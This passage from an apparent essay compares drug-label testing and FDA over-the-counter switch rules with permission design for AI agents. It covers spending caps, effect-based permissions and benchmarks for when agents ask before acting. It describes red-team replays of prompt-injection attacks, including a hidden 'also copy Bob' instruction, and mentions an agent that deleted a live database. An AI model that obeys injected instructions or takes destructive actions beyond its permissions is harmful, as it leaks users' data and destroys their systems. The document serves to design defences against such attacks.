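Here B is the repair's "blast radius" (how much of the system it could affect), Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration, and r is the repair's reversibility rating from 0 to 1. By default, the agent goes ahead without review if the score is at least 0.6. Rolling back a configuration has a reversibility rating of 0.90 and always passes. A restart has a rating of 0.10, so it passes only if its blast radius is below about 44 percent of the largest.

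The weakness is that Bmax depends on which repairs are on the list, whereas a drug regulator would not accept a dose just because the other doses on offer were larger. Suppose blast radius is the number of servers affected. A restart that affects 4 servers when the broadest option would affect 10 scores 0.64, and so does one that affects 4,000 when the broadest option would affect 10,000. The agent may carry out either one without review.

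An absolute measure avoids this problem. The misuse margin of an action is how far foreseeable wrong use can go before it does serious harm. For losses in money, it can be a simple ratio:

misuse margin = loss the user can bear / largest loss before someone notices

When an agent can repeat an action, the largest possible loss is the largest loss from a single error, times the number of repetitions per hour, times the hours until someone notices.

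Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 on a purchase without asking. It misunderstands an instruction and buys 20 items an hour while its user is asleep for 8 hours:

$50 × 20 × 8 = $8,000

If the user can bear a loss of $1,000, the misuse margin is 0.125. The $50 limit applies to each purchase and doesn't restrict how many the agent makes. A daily cap of $200 would stop the agent after four $50 purchases and raise the margin to 1,000 / 200 = 5. Small changes in circumstances can still reduce that margin substantially.

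| Limits and circumstances | Largest loss | Misuse margin |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a purchase, no daily cap, 8 hours unnoticed | $8,000 | 0.125 |
| $200 daily cap, noticed the same day | $200 | 5 |
| $200 daily cap that resets at midnight, during the 8 hours | $400 | 2.5 |
| Four agents, each with its own $200 daily cap, noticed the same day | $800 | 1.25 |
| $200 daily cap, noticed on the fifth day | $1,000 | 1 |

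A margin of 5 is twice that of paracetamol, but the two are not quite comparable because the limit on a paracetamol packet is only advice, and American shops will sell a customer as many packets as they like. A payment system, by contrast, can refuse the agent's fifth purchase. If the cap holds, the user needs the rest of the margin only for what the cap misses, such as late detection, a second agent or a $40 purchase that turns out to be a monthly subscription.

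A cap should also be no higher than the agent's task requires, even if the user can afford to lose more. Where the FDA has set no maximum daily dose for an over-the-counter ingredient, its regulations allow only the amount "reasonably required to achieve its intended effect" (FDA, 2016). Similarly, the principle of least privilege in computer security limits a program to the access its task needs. A user whose agent normally spends $60 a day could set the cap at $80 and have a margin of 12.5.

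How large a loss is bearable depends on who bears it. A company may not notice losing $1,000, but a student may need that money for rent. A user should not decide how much other people can bear to lose.

These sums also show that an approval step limits how fast an agent can act, even if the reviewer approves every purchase without reading, because the reviewer has to be awake to approve it. A catch rate doesn't measure this effect. A developer who removes the approval step should therefore put another limit on the agent's speed.

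Some decisions cannot wait for a person, such as blocking an address that is attacking a website. For these, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an accountable person approve an "action envelope" in advance, defining what the agent may do and within what bounds. One of its examples is a block with a rate limit and an automatic expiry. The expiry is especially useful because it ends a mistaken block even if nobody notices the mistake.

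The proposal also lists five properties for deciding how far to automate an action: the severity of an error, reversibility, urgency, whether the result can be independently checked, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. It describes actions inside an envelope as reversible, but its rule for assigning actions to an envelope also allows urgent, irreversible ones if there is an independent check. The check could justify this only if it came before the action, since a later check could not prevent the damage.

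### Permissions for effects

Most software permissions cover tools. Permission to send email, for example, does not specify what the email can say or who can receive it. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose giving agents permission for effects instead, such as "disclose this summary to Alice" or "spend at most $50". Software outside the agent would check each action's possible effects against the permission before allowing the action. If a document the agent reads contains the instruction "also copy Bob", the agent might try to obey, but the check would block the message.

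They also rank effects by reversibility. An agent may have standing permission for effects that are trivial to reverse or that it can compensate for, but irreversible ones need fresh human approval. Sources disagree about where purchases belong. Wei and Xiong count spending as irreversible when there is no practical way to get the money back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists purchases among the irreversible actions that always need confirmation, yet its escalation rule also includes an autonomous spending limit, which would serve little purpose if every purchase needed approval. Waghmare and Sufi's R2 class, which has a pre-approved budget, suits a refundable purchase better. A non-refundable plane ticket belongs in a stricter class, even at the same price.

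For the misuse margin, the most useful part of Wei and Xiong's proposal is how it handles several agents. Two agents that may each make one purchase can together make two, and a job split into *n* tasks, each with its own budget, can spend *n* budgets. Similarly, someone taking several paracetamol products can stay within the limit for each and still exceed the limit for the total. Wei and Xiong propose a single ledger for each user. Before spending anything, an agent must reserve the money from the shared budget, and the ledger checks the balance and makes the reservation in one step. Otherwise two agents could both see the last $50 and both spend it. Each purchase also carries an identifier, so that a retry after a lost connection does not pay twice.

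Wei and Xiong prove that committed spending cannot exceed the budget if the ledger is available and services report honestly what they did, but they have not measured how the system works in practice. Still, people who take several medicines have nothing comparable and must add up their doses themselves from small print, often while ill.

### Actions without a dose-response curve

Financial losses can be calculated this way because they add up with each purchase. Toxicologists call the relationship between amount and harm a dose-response curve, and many agent actions don't have one. One email can disclose everything in a confidential file, and sending it a hundred more times may add little harm, so halving the number of emails an agent may send does not halve the harm the first one can do.

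Drug regulators have the same difficulty with some side effects. The European Commission distinguishes between reactions that exaggerate a drug's known effects, which normally depend on the dose, and reactions that nobody would expect from its pharmacology. Paracetamol can cause rare but serious skin reactions, and the FDA warns that they can occur even in people who have taken it before without trouble. A wide gap between the effective and toxic doses offers little protection against such reactions. Regulators have to count cases, which is one reason the Commission normally expects about five years of widespread prescription use before a switch.

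Incident records could do the same for agents, but only if they were combined with records of ordinary use. The 2025 case in which an agent deleted a live database shows that this can happen. To estimate how often it happens, someone would also have to count the sessions in which agents had access to a live database and did not damage it.

Small samples are another problem. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* bases its reversibility ratings on 30 labelled recovery records covering five types of repair, or six per type if spread evenly. Even if all six recoveries of one type had succeeded, the true failure rate for that type could still be almost 40 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

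Red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, can find dangers before they turn up in incident records. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded tests in which attackers had hidden instructions in material that an agent would read. In 29 runs, they could link the attacker's success to a particular action. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have held 18 of these actions for approval. A stricter rule would have held all 29, because it also required approval before an agent that had already read some data could contact an outside address that was not on an approved list. The other 11 were caught only because the stricter rule treated web requests as a possible leak. Reading a private file and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both can pass the file's contents to the site, much as two drugs that are safe separately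 can do harm when taken together.

The stricter rule added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced in 1,209 ordinary runs. But both rules interrupted people often. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished under the stricter rule without a request. In practice, the rule would stop a smaller share of attacks than 29 out of 29, because a user who sees a request in most tasks may well approve the dangerous one too. All the recordings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and newer agents may respond differently to the same attacks.

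Red-teaming is well suited to finding the most harmful single error an agent could make. Testers can take a copy of the system, give themselves the same permissions the agent would have, and look for the worst thing they can do in one step. The results are poor evidence of how often harm will occur in ordinary use, because testers choose the attacks. But if testers can delete a database that has no snapshot, the developer does not need a failure rate to know that the permission is too broad.

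## Studies of whether people choose correctly from a label

Two kinds of study examine how often people make mistakes with over-the-counter medicines. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label, and a self-selection study tests whether they then correctly decide if the medicine is suitable for them. Someone can understand the label and still choose wrongly. For example, they may know that people on blood thinners should ask a doctor first but not know that the warfarin they take is a blood thinner.

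### Testing whether people understand

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that a company first list the messages a buyer has to understand, such as the dose and who should not take the drug. The messages with the most serious medical consequences become the primary objectives, and the company sets a comprehension target for each before testing anyone. The Government of Canada's *Guidance on switching from prescription to non-prescription status* generally calls for a target of at least 80 percent for the major safety and efficacy messages.

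Researchers then recruit a broad sample of the public, often in shopping malls, using advertisements that do not mention the drug. The sample has to include enough people who read poorly. The FDA does not accept years of schooling as a substitute for a reading test. In its own study of a naloxone label, 134 of the 185 adults who tested as having low literacy had finished high school.

Participants can look at the label throughout. Many questions are about imaginary people, such as a pregnant woman called Sally who wants to take Drug X. Participants have an even chance of guessing "okay" or "not okay" correctly, so the interviewer then asks them to explain their answer. The FDA also advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, because people who don't know the answer will pick it as the responsible choice.

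Lenient scoring can make a label seem better understood than it is. Orlistat, a weight-loss drug, can interfere with vitamin absorption, so its label told people to take a daily multivitamin. One question in a comprehension study asked what a user worried about vitamins should do. The company counted 93 percent of answers from the general sample as correct or acceptable, including "ask a doctor" and "eat a more balanced diet". When FDA reviewers excluded the vague answers, the figure fell to 69 percent.

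Brass's *Using clinical research to inform regulatory decisions for OTC drugs* describes a way to detect caution that the label did not prompt. In a study of omeprazole, a heartburn drug, participants imagined that they were also taking phenytoin, a seizure medicine that the label warned about. Ninety percent said they would not use omeprazole or would ask their doctor. When the researchers asked a similar question about Prozac, an antidepressant the label did not mention, more than half gave the same cautious answers.

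A rough correction is possible. Suppose that people who missed the phenytoin warning were as cautious as people were about Prozac, and take "more than half" as exactly half. If k is the share who understood the warning, then:

0.90 = k + 0.5 × (1 − k)

This gives k = 0.80, so about 80 percent understood the warning and another 10 percent were right only because they were cautious. The true share who understood would be somewhat lower, because more than half were cautious about Prozac.

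### Testing whether people choose correctly for themselves

A self-selection study asks participants about themselves instead of Sally. After reading the label, each person answers an open question such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?", and the interviewer again asks why. The interviewer asks about medical history only afterwards, according to FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), because a diabetic participant who was asked about diabetes first would know to look for it on the label. Researchers then check the answer against the medical history, although some studies also need a physical examination or laboratory tests. Asking whether people would buy the drug is not an adequate substitute, because they may be thinking of the price or of someone else at home.

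Most shoppers can safely take most over-the-counter drugs, so an ordinary sample contains few of the people a regulator worries about most. If 2 percent of shoppers have a condition that rules out the drug, a study of 400 would include about eight of them. Researchers can enrich the sample by deliberately recruiting people who should not take the drug.

Some apparently wrong answers are harmless. The FDA gives the example of a 54-year-old who chooses a drug labelled for people aged 55 and over, but explains that they turn 55 within the month. A company may count this answer as correct if the study protocol lists such "mitigating factors" in advance and the FDA can audit each decision. If the company later uses a factor it did not anticipate, it has to explain why. Without these rules, a company could pass a failed study by finding reasons afterwards to excuse enough of the wrong answers.

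### One study, three possible results

The results fit in a two-by-two table. The numbers below are made up.

| | Suitable for the drug | Not suitable for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to take it | A = 235 (correct) | B = 18 (incorrect) |
| Chose not to take it | C = 15 (incorrect) | D = 132 (correct) |

The FDA suggests three possible measures for the primary endpoint, the result that determines whether the study succeeds. Suppose the target is 85 percent.

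| Measure | Formula | Result | Lower 95% limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices among everyone | (A + D) / (A + B + C + D) | 91.8% | 89% | Pass |
| Correct choices among people who chose the drug | A / (A + B) | 92.9% | 89% | Pass |
| Correct choices among people who should not take it | D / (B + D) | 88.0% | 82% | Fail |

The last measure is above the 85 percent target but still fails. A different 150 unsuitable people might have done worse, so the FDA counts a study as a success only when the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, is above the target. Here the lower end is about 82 percent. At least 137 of the 150 people would have had to choose correctly for the study to succeed on this measure, and only 132 did.

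The first two measures also depend on whom the researchers recruit. Suppose they had recruited 1,000 suitable people instead of 250, and the same 94 percent of them had chosen the drug. Accuracy among people who chose it would rise from 92.9 to 98.1 percent, though nobody had read the label any better. Accuracy among unsuitable people would stay at 88 percent. This is a good reason to judge a dangerous drug by accuracy among unsuitable people, and to make the company commit to its endpoint before the study starts, as the FDA requests.

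Accuracy among unsuitable people is also a flawed measure, because a label so frightening that nobody took the drug would score 100 percent. Reporting a fourth figure, A / (A + C), the share of suitable people who chose the drug, addresses this. In the example it is 94 percent.

### The naloxone label

The FDA has run one of these studies itself. In 2015, some companies told the agency that they lacked the resources to test a label for over-the-counter naloxone, so the FDA wrote a model label and hired contractors to test it. *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes interviews with 710 people in the summer of 2018. Of these, 430 used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 were teenagers and 140 were other adults. Each participant imagined using naloxone on a friend and talked through the steps, then answered questions about imaginary emergencies.

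| Message | Target | Correct or acceptable | Lower 95% limit | Low-literacy participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| All three steps above | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 67.5% |
| Repeat doses if needed | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
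| What naloxone is for | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

Six of the eight messages met their targets. The instruction to call 911 immediately, which the FDA considered the most important message, narrowly missed its target. Of the 69 people who got it wrong, 44 would have called, but only after waiting to see whether the dose worked or the friend woke up.

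The first three steps had 30, 13 and 69 failures, so at most 112 people failed any of them, but 134 people failed the three-step sequence. At least 22 people therefore failed the sequence without failing any single step. Some of them may have got the order wrong, since seven people said they would give a dose before checking their friend. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, warns that a high average score can conceal failure on a few high-risk messages. It gives the example of a pilot label for a contraceptive pill, which met a 95 percent mark on 10 of 11 primary messages but reached only 89 percent on the warning about previous blood clots.

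The results also depended on how leniently the scorers treated vague answers. When asked what naloxone is for, 96.5 percent of participants gave a correct or acceptable answer, but only 60.1 percent gave a strictly correct one. After the study, FDA reviewers found that 22 of the people who had missed the 911 step had mentioned calling 911 elsewhere in the interview. Counting them all as correct would raise the lower limit to about 91 percent, enough to pass. The agency still officially counted the result as a miss, but it treated the extra answers as a sign that comprehension was better than the official result indicated.

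The FDA then accepted the label anyway, and recommended that companies try to improve the 911 instruction. Under the 2010 guidance, a study succeeds only when the lower limit is above the target, but FDA slides for a 2023 advisory meeting, *sNDA 208411 / S-006 Narcan (naloxone hydrochloride) nasal spray, 4 mg* (Green, 2023), describe thresholds as "targets, not hard pass/fail thresholds". The flexible reading is easy to defend for naloxone, because a bystander who gives a dose but forgets to call 911 still does more good than one who has no naloxone. The FDA approved the first over-the-counter naloxone spray in 2023 and another in June 2026 (FDA, 2026).

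### Omeprazole and orlistat

People tend to understand individual statements on a drug label. The review *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that 95 percent of participants in an omeprazole study understood that the dose was one tablet, and that comprehension of basic facts on a statin label was about as high. The review also finds that rates of correct answers may be lower in self-selection studies, where people must apply several statements to themselves at once.

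Omeprazole also did well in *Self-selection and use patterns of over-the-counter omeprazole for frequent heartburn* (Fendrick, Shaw and colleagues, 2004), a study based on interviews at five American shopping malls. Of 1,999 people who said they had heartburn, 866 decided that the product was right for them and bought it. More than 90 percent of participants had heartburn at least two days a week, the frequency the product is meant for.

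This is a good result, but mostly for accuracy among people who chose the drug, A / (A + B). We can learn little from it about how many buyers had a reason to avoid omeprazole, or how many of the 1,133 people who did not buy it could have benefited. Procter & Gamble's research institute funded the study, and a company has reason to prefer the measure that gives the best-looking result.

People did far worse with orlistat, by the FDA's count of correct answers. Researchers at 18 pharmacies showed people the packet and asked whether the medicine was appropriate for them. Brass reports that 543 of 681 said yes, and the rest said no or were not sure.

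| | Chose correctly | Chose incorrectly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason on the label to avoid it or ask first | 209 | 7 | 96.8% |
| At least one such reason | 107 | 358 | 23.0% |
| Everyone | 316 | 365 | 46.4% |

Nearly all the participants who could take orlistat freely said they could take it, but so did most of those with a warning that applied to them. For conditions listed under "do not use", between 35 and 50 percent of the participants affected chose correctly. One of the two participants taking cyclosporine, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, chose to use orlistat.

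Poor wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the separate comprehension study, nearly everyone in the general sample understood 12 of the 13 warnings, and 96 percent understood the one about cyclosporine. The two studies used somewhat different labels, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap this large suggests that people can understand a warning when it is about someone else and still miss that it applies to them.

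The scoring may account for part of the gap. Where the label said to ask a doctor first, "yes, but I need to ask my doctor" counted as correct and a plain "yes" did not, though some people who said "yes" may have intended to ask. Later telephone interviews give this explanation little support, since at most half of the users to whom each of these warnings applied reported asking a doctor.

A label that says "for overweight adults" relies on people knowing whether they are overweight, and some participants were also wrong about this. Eight percent of those who went on to use orlistat had a body mass index in the normal range, but none of the participants thought they were of normal height and weight.

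An FDA advisory panel nevertheless voted 11 to 3 for over-the-counter sale in January 2006, largely because it considered the drug safe, according to The Tan Sheet's *Alli Makes Passing Grade On Safety; Advisory Committee Debates Benefit*. The panel also asked the company to rework the label and run follow-up studies, the Sun Journal reported. A poor self-selection result matters less when a drug does little harm to the wrong people who take it, but this drug could still harm transplant patients.

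A label's poor test result can help a company's case. Avanafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, is dangerous for people taking nitrates, a type of heart medicine. In a study of 509 people, 57.3 percent chose correctly using the label alone and 90.6 percent did when they also used a web app, according to Citeline's *Petros’ ED Drug OTC Self-Selection Study Checks Nitrate Patient*. The company wanted the low score as well as the high one, because a company that wants the FDA to allow an extra step such as an app has to show that the label alone is insufficient, as Urology Times (2024) explains.

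### What users understand about an agent's permissions

Someone who connects an AI agent to their email sees a short description and decides whether to go ahead. A comprehension study would test whether they know what they have allowed.

The user studies of 2025 and 2026 only come close to answering this question. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into its testers' permission prompts, 86.4 percent did not refuse it. Some may have misunderstood the command, and others may not have read it. Clearer wording would help only the first group. An FDA-style interviewer could tell the groups apart by leaving the prompt on the screen and asking users what would happen if they approved it, and why they thought so.

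The same doubt applies to the broad approval rules that many Claude Code users had written. A user might have known how much a rule allowed and accepted the risk, or might have thought it covered only the command they were looking at.

The Prozac problem also affects *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), whose participants avoided manipulation mostly by being cautious. To find out whether participants had recognised the manipulation, researchers would need to include harmless surprises and count how often participants stopped for those too.

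A comprehension question for an email permission might look like this: "Priya has allowed her agent to send email from her account. A stranger writes to ask for a copy of her rental contract. Could the agent send it without asking Priya? Why do you say that?" The sample should include people who are not used to computers, just as drug studies include people who read poorly. The target for correct answers should be higher for permission to send documents than for permission to sort them into folders.

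An agent's permission may be wider than the instruction the user gave, a problem drug labels don't have because a tablet contains what the packet lists. Wei and Xiong describe how an instruction to send a summary to Alice becomes a general credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. A user can therefore understand the instruction perfectly and still wrongly believe that the agent can write only to Alice. Researchers therefore have to score answers against what the software enforces rather than the text on the screen.

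The user also agrees to the task before the agent has decided how to do it. In another of Wei and Xiong's examples, an agent could draft a report from approved records either on the user's own machine or by sending the records to an outside analysis service. A comprehension study should ask about the outside service, since a user who pictures the work happening only on their own machine has not understood what they are allowing.

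The FDA may ask for another comprehension study when a company makes a substantive change to a drug's label. An AI agent's tools can change what they do while their names and settings stay the same, so the permission screen should be retested when a tool changes, even if the wording on the screen is identical.

A person can understand a permission and still not know whether to grant it. A self-selection study for an email agent would recruit some people who probably should not turn it on, such as a therapist whose inbox contains messages from patients. After reading the description, each participant would say whether the agent was okay for them to use. Only then would researchers ask what was in the inbox, and they might check a sample of it with the participant's consent. Orlistat users were wrong about their own weight, and people are likely to be at least as inaccurate about what ten years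 of their own email contains.

The naloxone study suggests that a public body might pay for some of this work. The agency wrote and tested the parts of the label that every naloxone product would share, and left each company to test the instructions for its own device. Agents from different companies also request many of the same permissions, including access to email, calendars and payments. A public body could write and test a standard description of each permission, so that developers would need to test only what is specific to their own products.

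### When an agent acts and when it asks

When an agent has permission to act in some cases but not in others, the agent does the self-selection, deciding whether each case is one in which it may act. The same two-by-two table applies, with only the labels changed.

| | Safe for the agent to act alone | Needs a human |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | A: correct | B: an action that someone should have reviewed |
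| Agent asked | C: a needless interruption | D: correct |

For an agent, D / (B + D) is the share of cases needing a human in which it asked, and A / (A + C) is the share of safe cases it completed without asking. If a benchmark reports only one of these measures, an agent can score 100 percent by always asking, for the first, or never asking, for the second.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading when cases that need a human are rare, as they usually are. For example, an agent might take 10,000 actions, 100 of which need a human, and do exactly as well as the participants in the invented drug study.

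| | Agent from the example | Always acts | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Asked when a human was needed | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Acted when it was safe | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Requests to the user | 682 | 0 | 10,000 |

The agent that never asks has the best overall accuracy but misses every case in which it should ask. A test set therefore needs extra cases of this kind, just as a drug study enrolls extra people who should not take the drug.

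An agent that asks about most of the cases that need a human still prevents little harm if the user doesn't read its requests. The agent from the example would ask 682 times, and only 88 of those requests would be about cases that need a human. Suppose all 100 of the cases that need a human are harmful, and the user refuses 13.6 percent of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did. The user would stop about 12 of the 88. The agent never asked about the other 12 cases, so about 88 of the 100 harmful actions would go ahead.

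Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded attacks comes close to a benchmark of this kind, although it tested fixed rules instead of the agent's own judgement. Their stricter rule would have made the agent ask in all 29 successful attacks, but a perfect score on 29 cases has a lower confidence limit of 88 percent, so it would miss a 90 percent target under the FDA's approach. The rule also interrupted most ordinary runs, so its behaviour is close to that of an agent that always asks.

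The test Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy certificates would show how much help an agent needs, but not whether the agent notices that it needs help. In a test of that judgement, the agent should get help only if it asks.

The FDA's methods suggest how to build such a test:

- Experts decide which cases need a human before the agent sees any of them. They also write down which apparent mistakes they will forgive, such as acting without asking when the user answered the same question an hour earlier.
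- Each risky case has a harmless twin. An agent might receive a request to send quarterly figures to the company's accountant, and then the same request with one letter changed in the address. An agent that asks both times is showing the caution that people showed about Prozac.
- The instructions contain no special reminder to ask when in doubt, unless the finished product will contain the same reminder. It would be like asking about diabetes before showing someone the label.
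- Testers report both sides of the table, and the agent passes only if the lower confidence limit for each is above its target.

In a drug label study, interviewers can ask "Why do you say that?", and the answer often shows how the person read the label. An agent will also give a reason, but that reason may not be what produced its decision. Testers get better evidence by giving the agent twin cases that differ in one detail and seeing whether its decision changes.

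The targets should depend on how much harm a single missed case can do. The FDA bases its targets on the medical significance of a wrong choice. Showing that an agent meets a strict target takes many test cases, even if the agent never fails to ask when it should.

| Target for asking when a human is needed | Risky cases required, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 85% | 23 |
| 95% | 72 |
| 99% | 368 |
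| 99.9% | 3,688 |

Recruiting 3,688 people who should not take a drug would be very difficult. Running an agent on 3,688 test cases is much easier, though writing the cases is hard. Running one case 3,688 times shows how consistently the agent handles that case, but not how it handles others, just as repeatedly interviewing one shopper would not show how other shoppers choose.

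## Trials of use without a professional, and electronic checks

An actual use trial starts where a self-selection study ends, once the participant has decided whether to use the drug. People buy the medicine, take it home and use it without professional guidance for weeks or months, while researchers record what they do. According to the FDA's overview at the Duke-Margolis meeting, the agency asks for such a trial only when it is unsure whether people will use the drug safely or appropriately on their own.

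Someone can choose the right drug and then double the dose, skip a blood test, or keep taking it after a new illness has made it unsuitable. An interview at a shopping mall cannot detect these errors because they happen later, while the person is using the drug. They matter more for a statin than for a headache tablet. People take statins for years and usually feel no different, so they need a blood test to find out whether the drug is working.

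### Three applications for lovastatin

Merck tried three times to sell the statin lovastatin (Mevacor) without a prescription in the United States. FDA advisers first considered it in July 2000, along with a Bristol-Myers Squibb statin. At that meeting, the FDA's Karen Lechter advised both companies to design label studies that did not assume people would understand how to use these drugs over the counter, according to Pink Sheet's *OTC Statin Physician Follow-Up Label Comprehension Not Shown*.

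Merck tried again in January 2005 with a 20 mg dose at about $1 a pill. The Hospitalist reported that the company wanted to sell it to men 45 and over and women 55 and over at moderate risk of heart disease. The label required more of users than most over-the-counter labels do. They had to test their LDL cholesterol, the type that statins are meant to lower, and see a doctor if it was above 129 mg/dL. Otherwise, they were to keep taking the drug every day and test once a year (Pink Sheet, *OTC Mevacor Label Illustrates New Approach Toward Approval*, 2004).

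The main evidence was an actual use trial called CUSTOM. More than 3,300 people looked at the product in a simulated shop and decided whether to buy it, and researchers followed the buyers for up to six months. MDedge gives the figures that troubled the panel. Nearly 43 percent of users had fewer than two risk factors for heart disease, and 55 percent had at least one condition that the label listed as a reason for caution. After starting treatment, 63 percent had the follow-up cholesterol test, and 36 percent of those had reached the LDL goal:

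0.63 × 0.36 = 0.23

About 23 percent of users took the follow-up test and reached the goal, 40 percent took it and missed the goal, and 37 percent had no follow-up result. A self-selection study would have found the people with too few risk factors, but not those who skipped the test.

Most of the panel agreed that the 20 mg dose was safe and effective, but the panel voted 20 to 3 against over-the-counter sale because of how people chose the drug and what they did afterwards. Some members also feared that people who needed a higher dose would settle for 20 mg, and that women would take the drug while pregnant. The consumer group Public Citizen testified that 11 percent of the women who decided to buy and use lovastatin in the same trial were under 45.

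Many CUSTOM participants who chose correctly had relied on a doctor's advice. This makes the trial harder to interpret, because it was supposed to show how people manage without a doctor. If the judgement came from the doctor, the trial is weak evidence that the label can replace one, although Merck could fairly have replied that a label works as intended when it leads people to consult their doctor.

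The FDA's review of a separate label study found that only 1 percent of respondents correctly said they could use lovastatin "right away", according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Says Mevacor OTC Label Needs “Major Revisions”*. Some of the others may have wanted to ask a doctor first, which is a much safer mistake than taking a drug that does not suit them.

### The 2007 study

Merck's third application relied on a new self-selection study, SELECT, with almost 1,500 participants. FDA staff again thought the drug was reasonably safe and effective for people at moderate risk who used it properly, but they did not think people understood the label well enough, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication*. The Hospitalist reported that in December 2007 the advisers voted 11 to 2 that the study had not shown that people could choose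 appropriately, and 10 to 2 against approval, with one abstention.

Drug Store News reported that when researchers judged participants' choices by what the participants knew of their own LDL levels, 98 percent of those who turned the drug down were right to do so, but only 16 percent of those who chose it were right. Both figures can easily occur together when few participants are suitable for the drug, as in the invented sample of 1,000 people below.

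| | Suitable for lovastatin | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it | 40 | 210 |
| Turned it down | 15 | 735 |

Of the 250 people who chose the drug, 40 (16 percent) decided correctly, as did 735 (98 percent) of the 750 who turned it down. The label works much better than the 16 percent suggests, because 78 percent of the unsuitable people in this sample correctly turned the drug down. Even so, about five in six packets sold in a shop would go to unsuitable customers.

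The people who wrongly chose the drug were unsuitable for different reasons. Pharmacy Times' *OTC MEVACOR GETS THUMBS DOWN AGAIN* (2008) reports that a quarter of the people who wanted the drug had too low a risk of heart disease to qualify. According to Public Citizen's testimony, 29 percent of the women who judged themselves suitable were under the minimum age of 55. More than 30 percent of the participants who already took a cholesterol-lowering drug thought the over-the-counter one was appropriate for them, and 55 percent of that group would have used it as a replacement.

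For someone at low risk, a cheap statin is mostly a waste of money, but someone who takes it in place of a stronger prescription may lose protection against a heart attack. A single percentage of correct choices gives these errors equal weight. It also leaves out the people who get no treatment under the existing rules. Merck's Edwin Hemwall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007) that fewer than a third of the 20 million Americans with moderately high cholesterol were being treated. This was a good argument for wider access, but SELECT gave little reason to think the drug would reach those who were untreated.

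### Britain's decision on simvastatin

Britain had already decided differently about a similar drug in 2004, when it moved 10 mg simvastatin from prescription-only to the pharmacy class for people at moderate risk of heart disease. A pharmacist could therefore ask about age, smoking and other medicines before selling it.

The 2005 American panel also heard calls to sell lovastatin from behind the pharmacy counter, according to Pink Sheet's *Mevacor Daily OTC Switch Rejected Based On Patient Inability To Self Select*, but American law had no such class of drugs. Merck later offered to sell lovastatin only in shops with a pharmacy. The drug would have sat on the open shelf, so customers could have consulted a pharmacist, but no one would have been required to question them.

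The British decision on low-dose statins relied on a pharmacist, while the American panel had to decide whether a label could replace one. The two countries were not really disagreeing about whether low doses are safe. Britain's decision alone does not show how well its pharmacists performed that role.

### Additional conditions for nonprescription use

Since 2025, American companies have also been able to require buyers to pass a check that is not done by a pharmacist. The rule, which the FDA (2024) published in December 2024, calls this check an additional condition for nonprescription use (ACNU). The check must be intended to ensure that people choose the drug correctly, use it correctly, or both. The rule took effect on 27 May 2025, after delays, according to Hayes (2025) in *Convergence*.

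The FDA's overview at the Duke-Margolis meeting gave two examples. In one, the buyer must give specific answers to a set of questions through a mobile app or an automated telephone line. In the other, the buyer must view instructions, such as a video, and then answer questions to confirm that they understood.

In both examples, the condition is what the buyer must do, and the app is only one way to carry it out. A company could use a telephone line instead, which would help people without a smartphone. The distinction would be useful for AI agents too. "Nobody may delete a colleague's files without asking" is a condition, separate from the software that enforces it. A developer can switch to a newer model without changing the condition, but would then have to test whether the new model applies it as well as the old one did.

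Normally a company can't sell exactly the same drug both with and without a prescription. Under the ACNU rule it can, because the condition counts as the difference between the two products. The company must file a separate application for the nonprescription version. People who cannot complete the questionnaire can still get the drug from a doctor, so the questionnaire does not have to handle every difficult case.

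The company also has to tell the FDA when an ACNU fails. A website fault that let buyers pay without finishing the questionnaire would presumably count. After companies complained that the draft requirement was burdensome, the FDA narrowed it in the final rule and clarified when a report is due. If a company does not implement the ACNU as the FDA approved it, the product can count as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

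A questionnaire cannot control who takes the tablets. The FDA advises people not to take one of these drugs without completing the extra step, even if a family member bought it. The package must also carry a warning about the step.

The FDA estimates that a buyer who no longer needs a doctor's appointment would save $33.62 per purchase, with a range from nothing to $67.23. But in July 2026 the FDA was still telling consumers that it had approved no drug with an ACNU, and it had approved none by early December. HBW Insight's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* suggested that the first application might be for a statin. As with avanafil, the company would first have to show that an ordinary label was not enough, and there is plenty of precedent for that with statins.

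### The TACTiC trial

AstraZeneca, which sells the statin rosuvastatin as Crestor, funded TACTiC, a trial of a 5 mg dose that people could buy through a web questionnaire. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) calls the trial the first experiment to show that people could correctly select and take a prescription statin without a clinician deciding whether they qualified.

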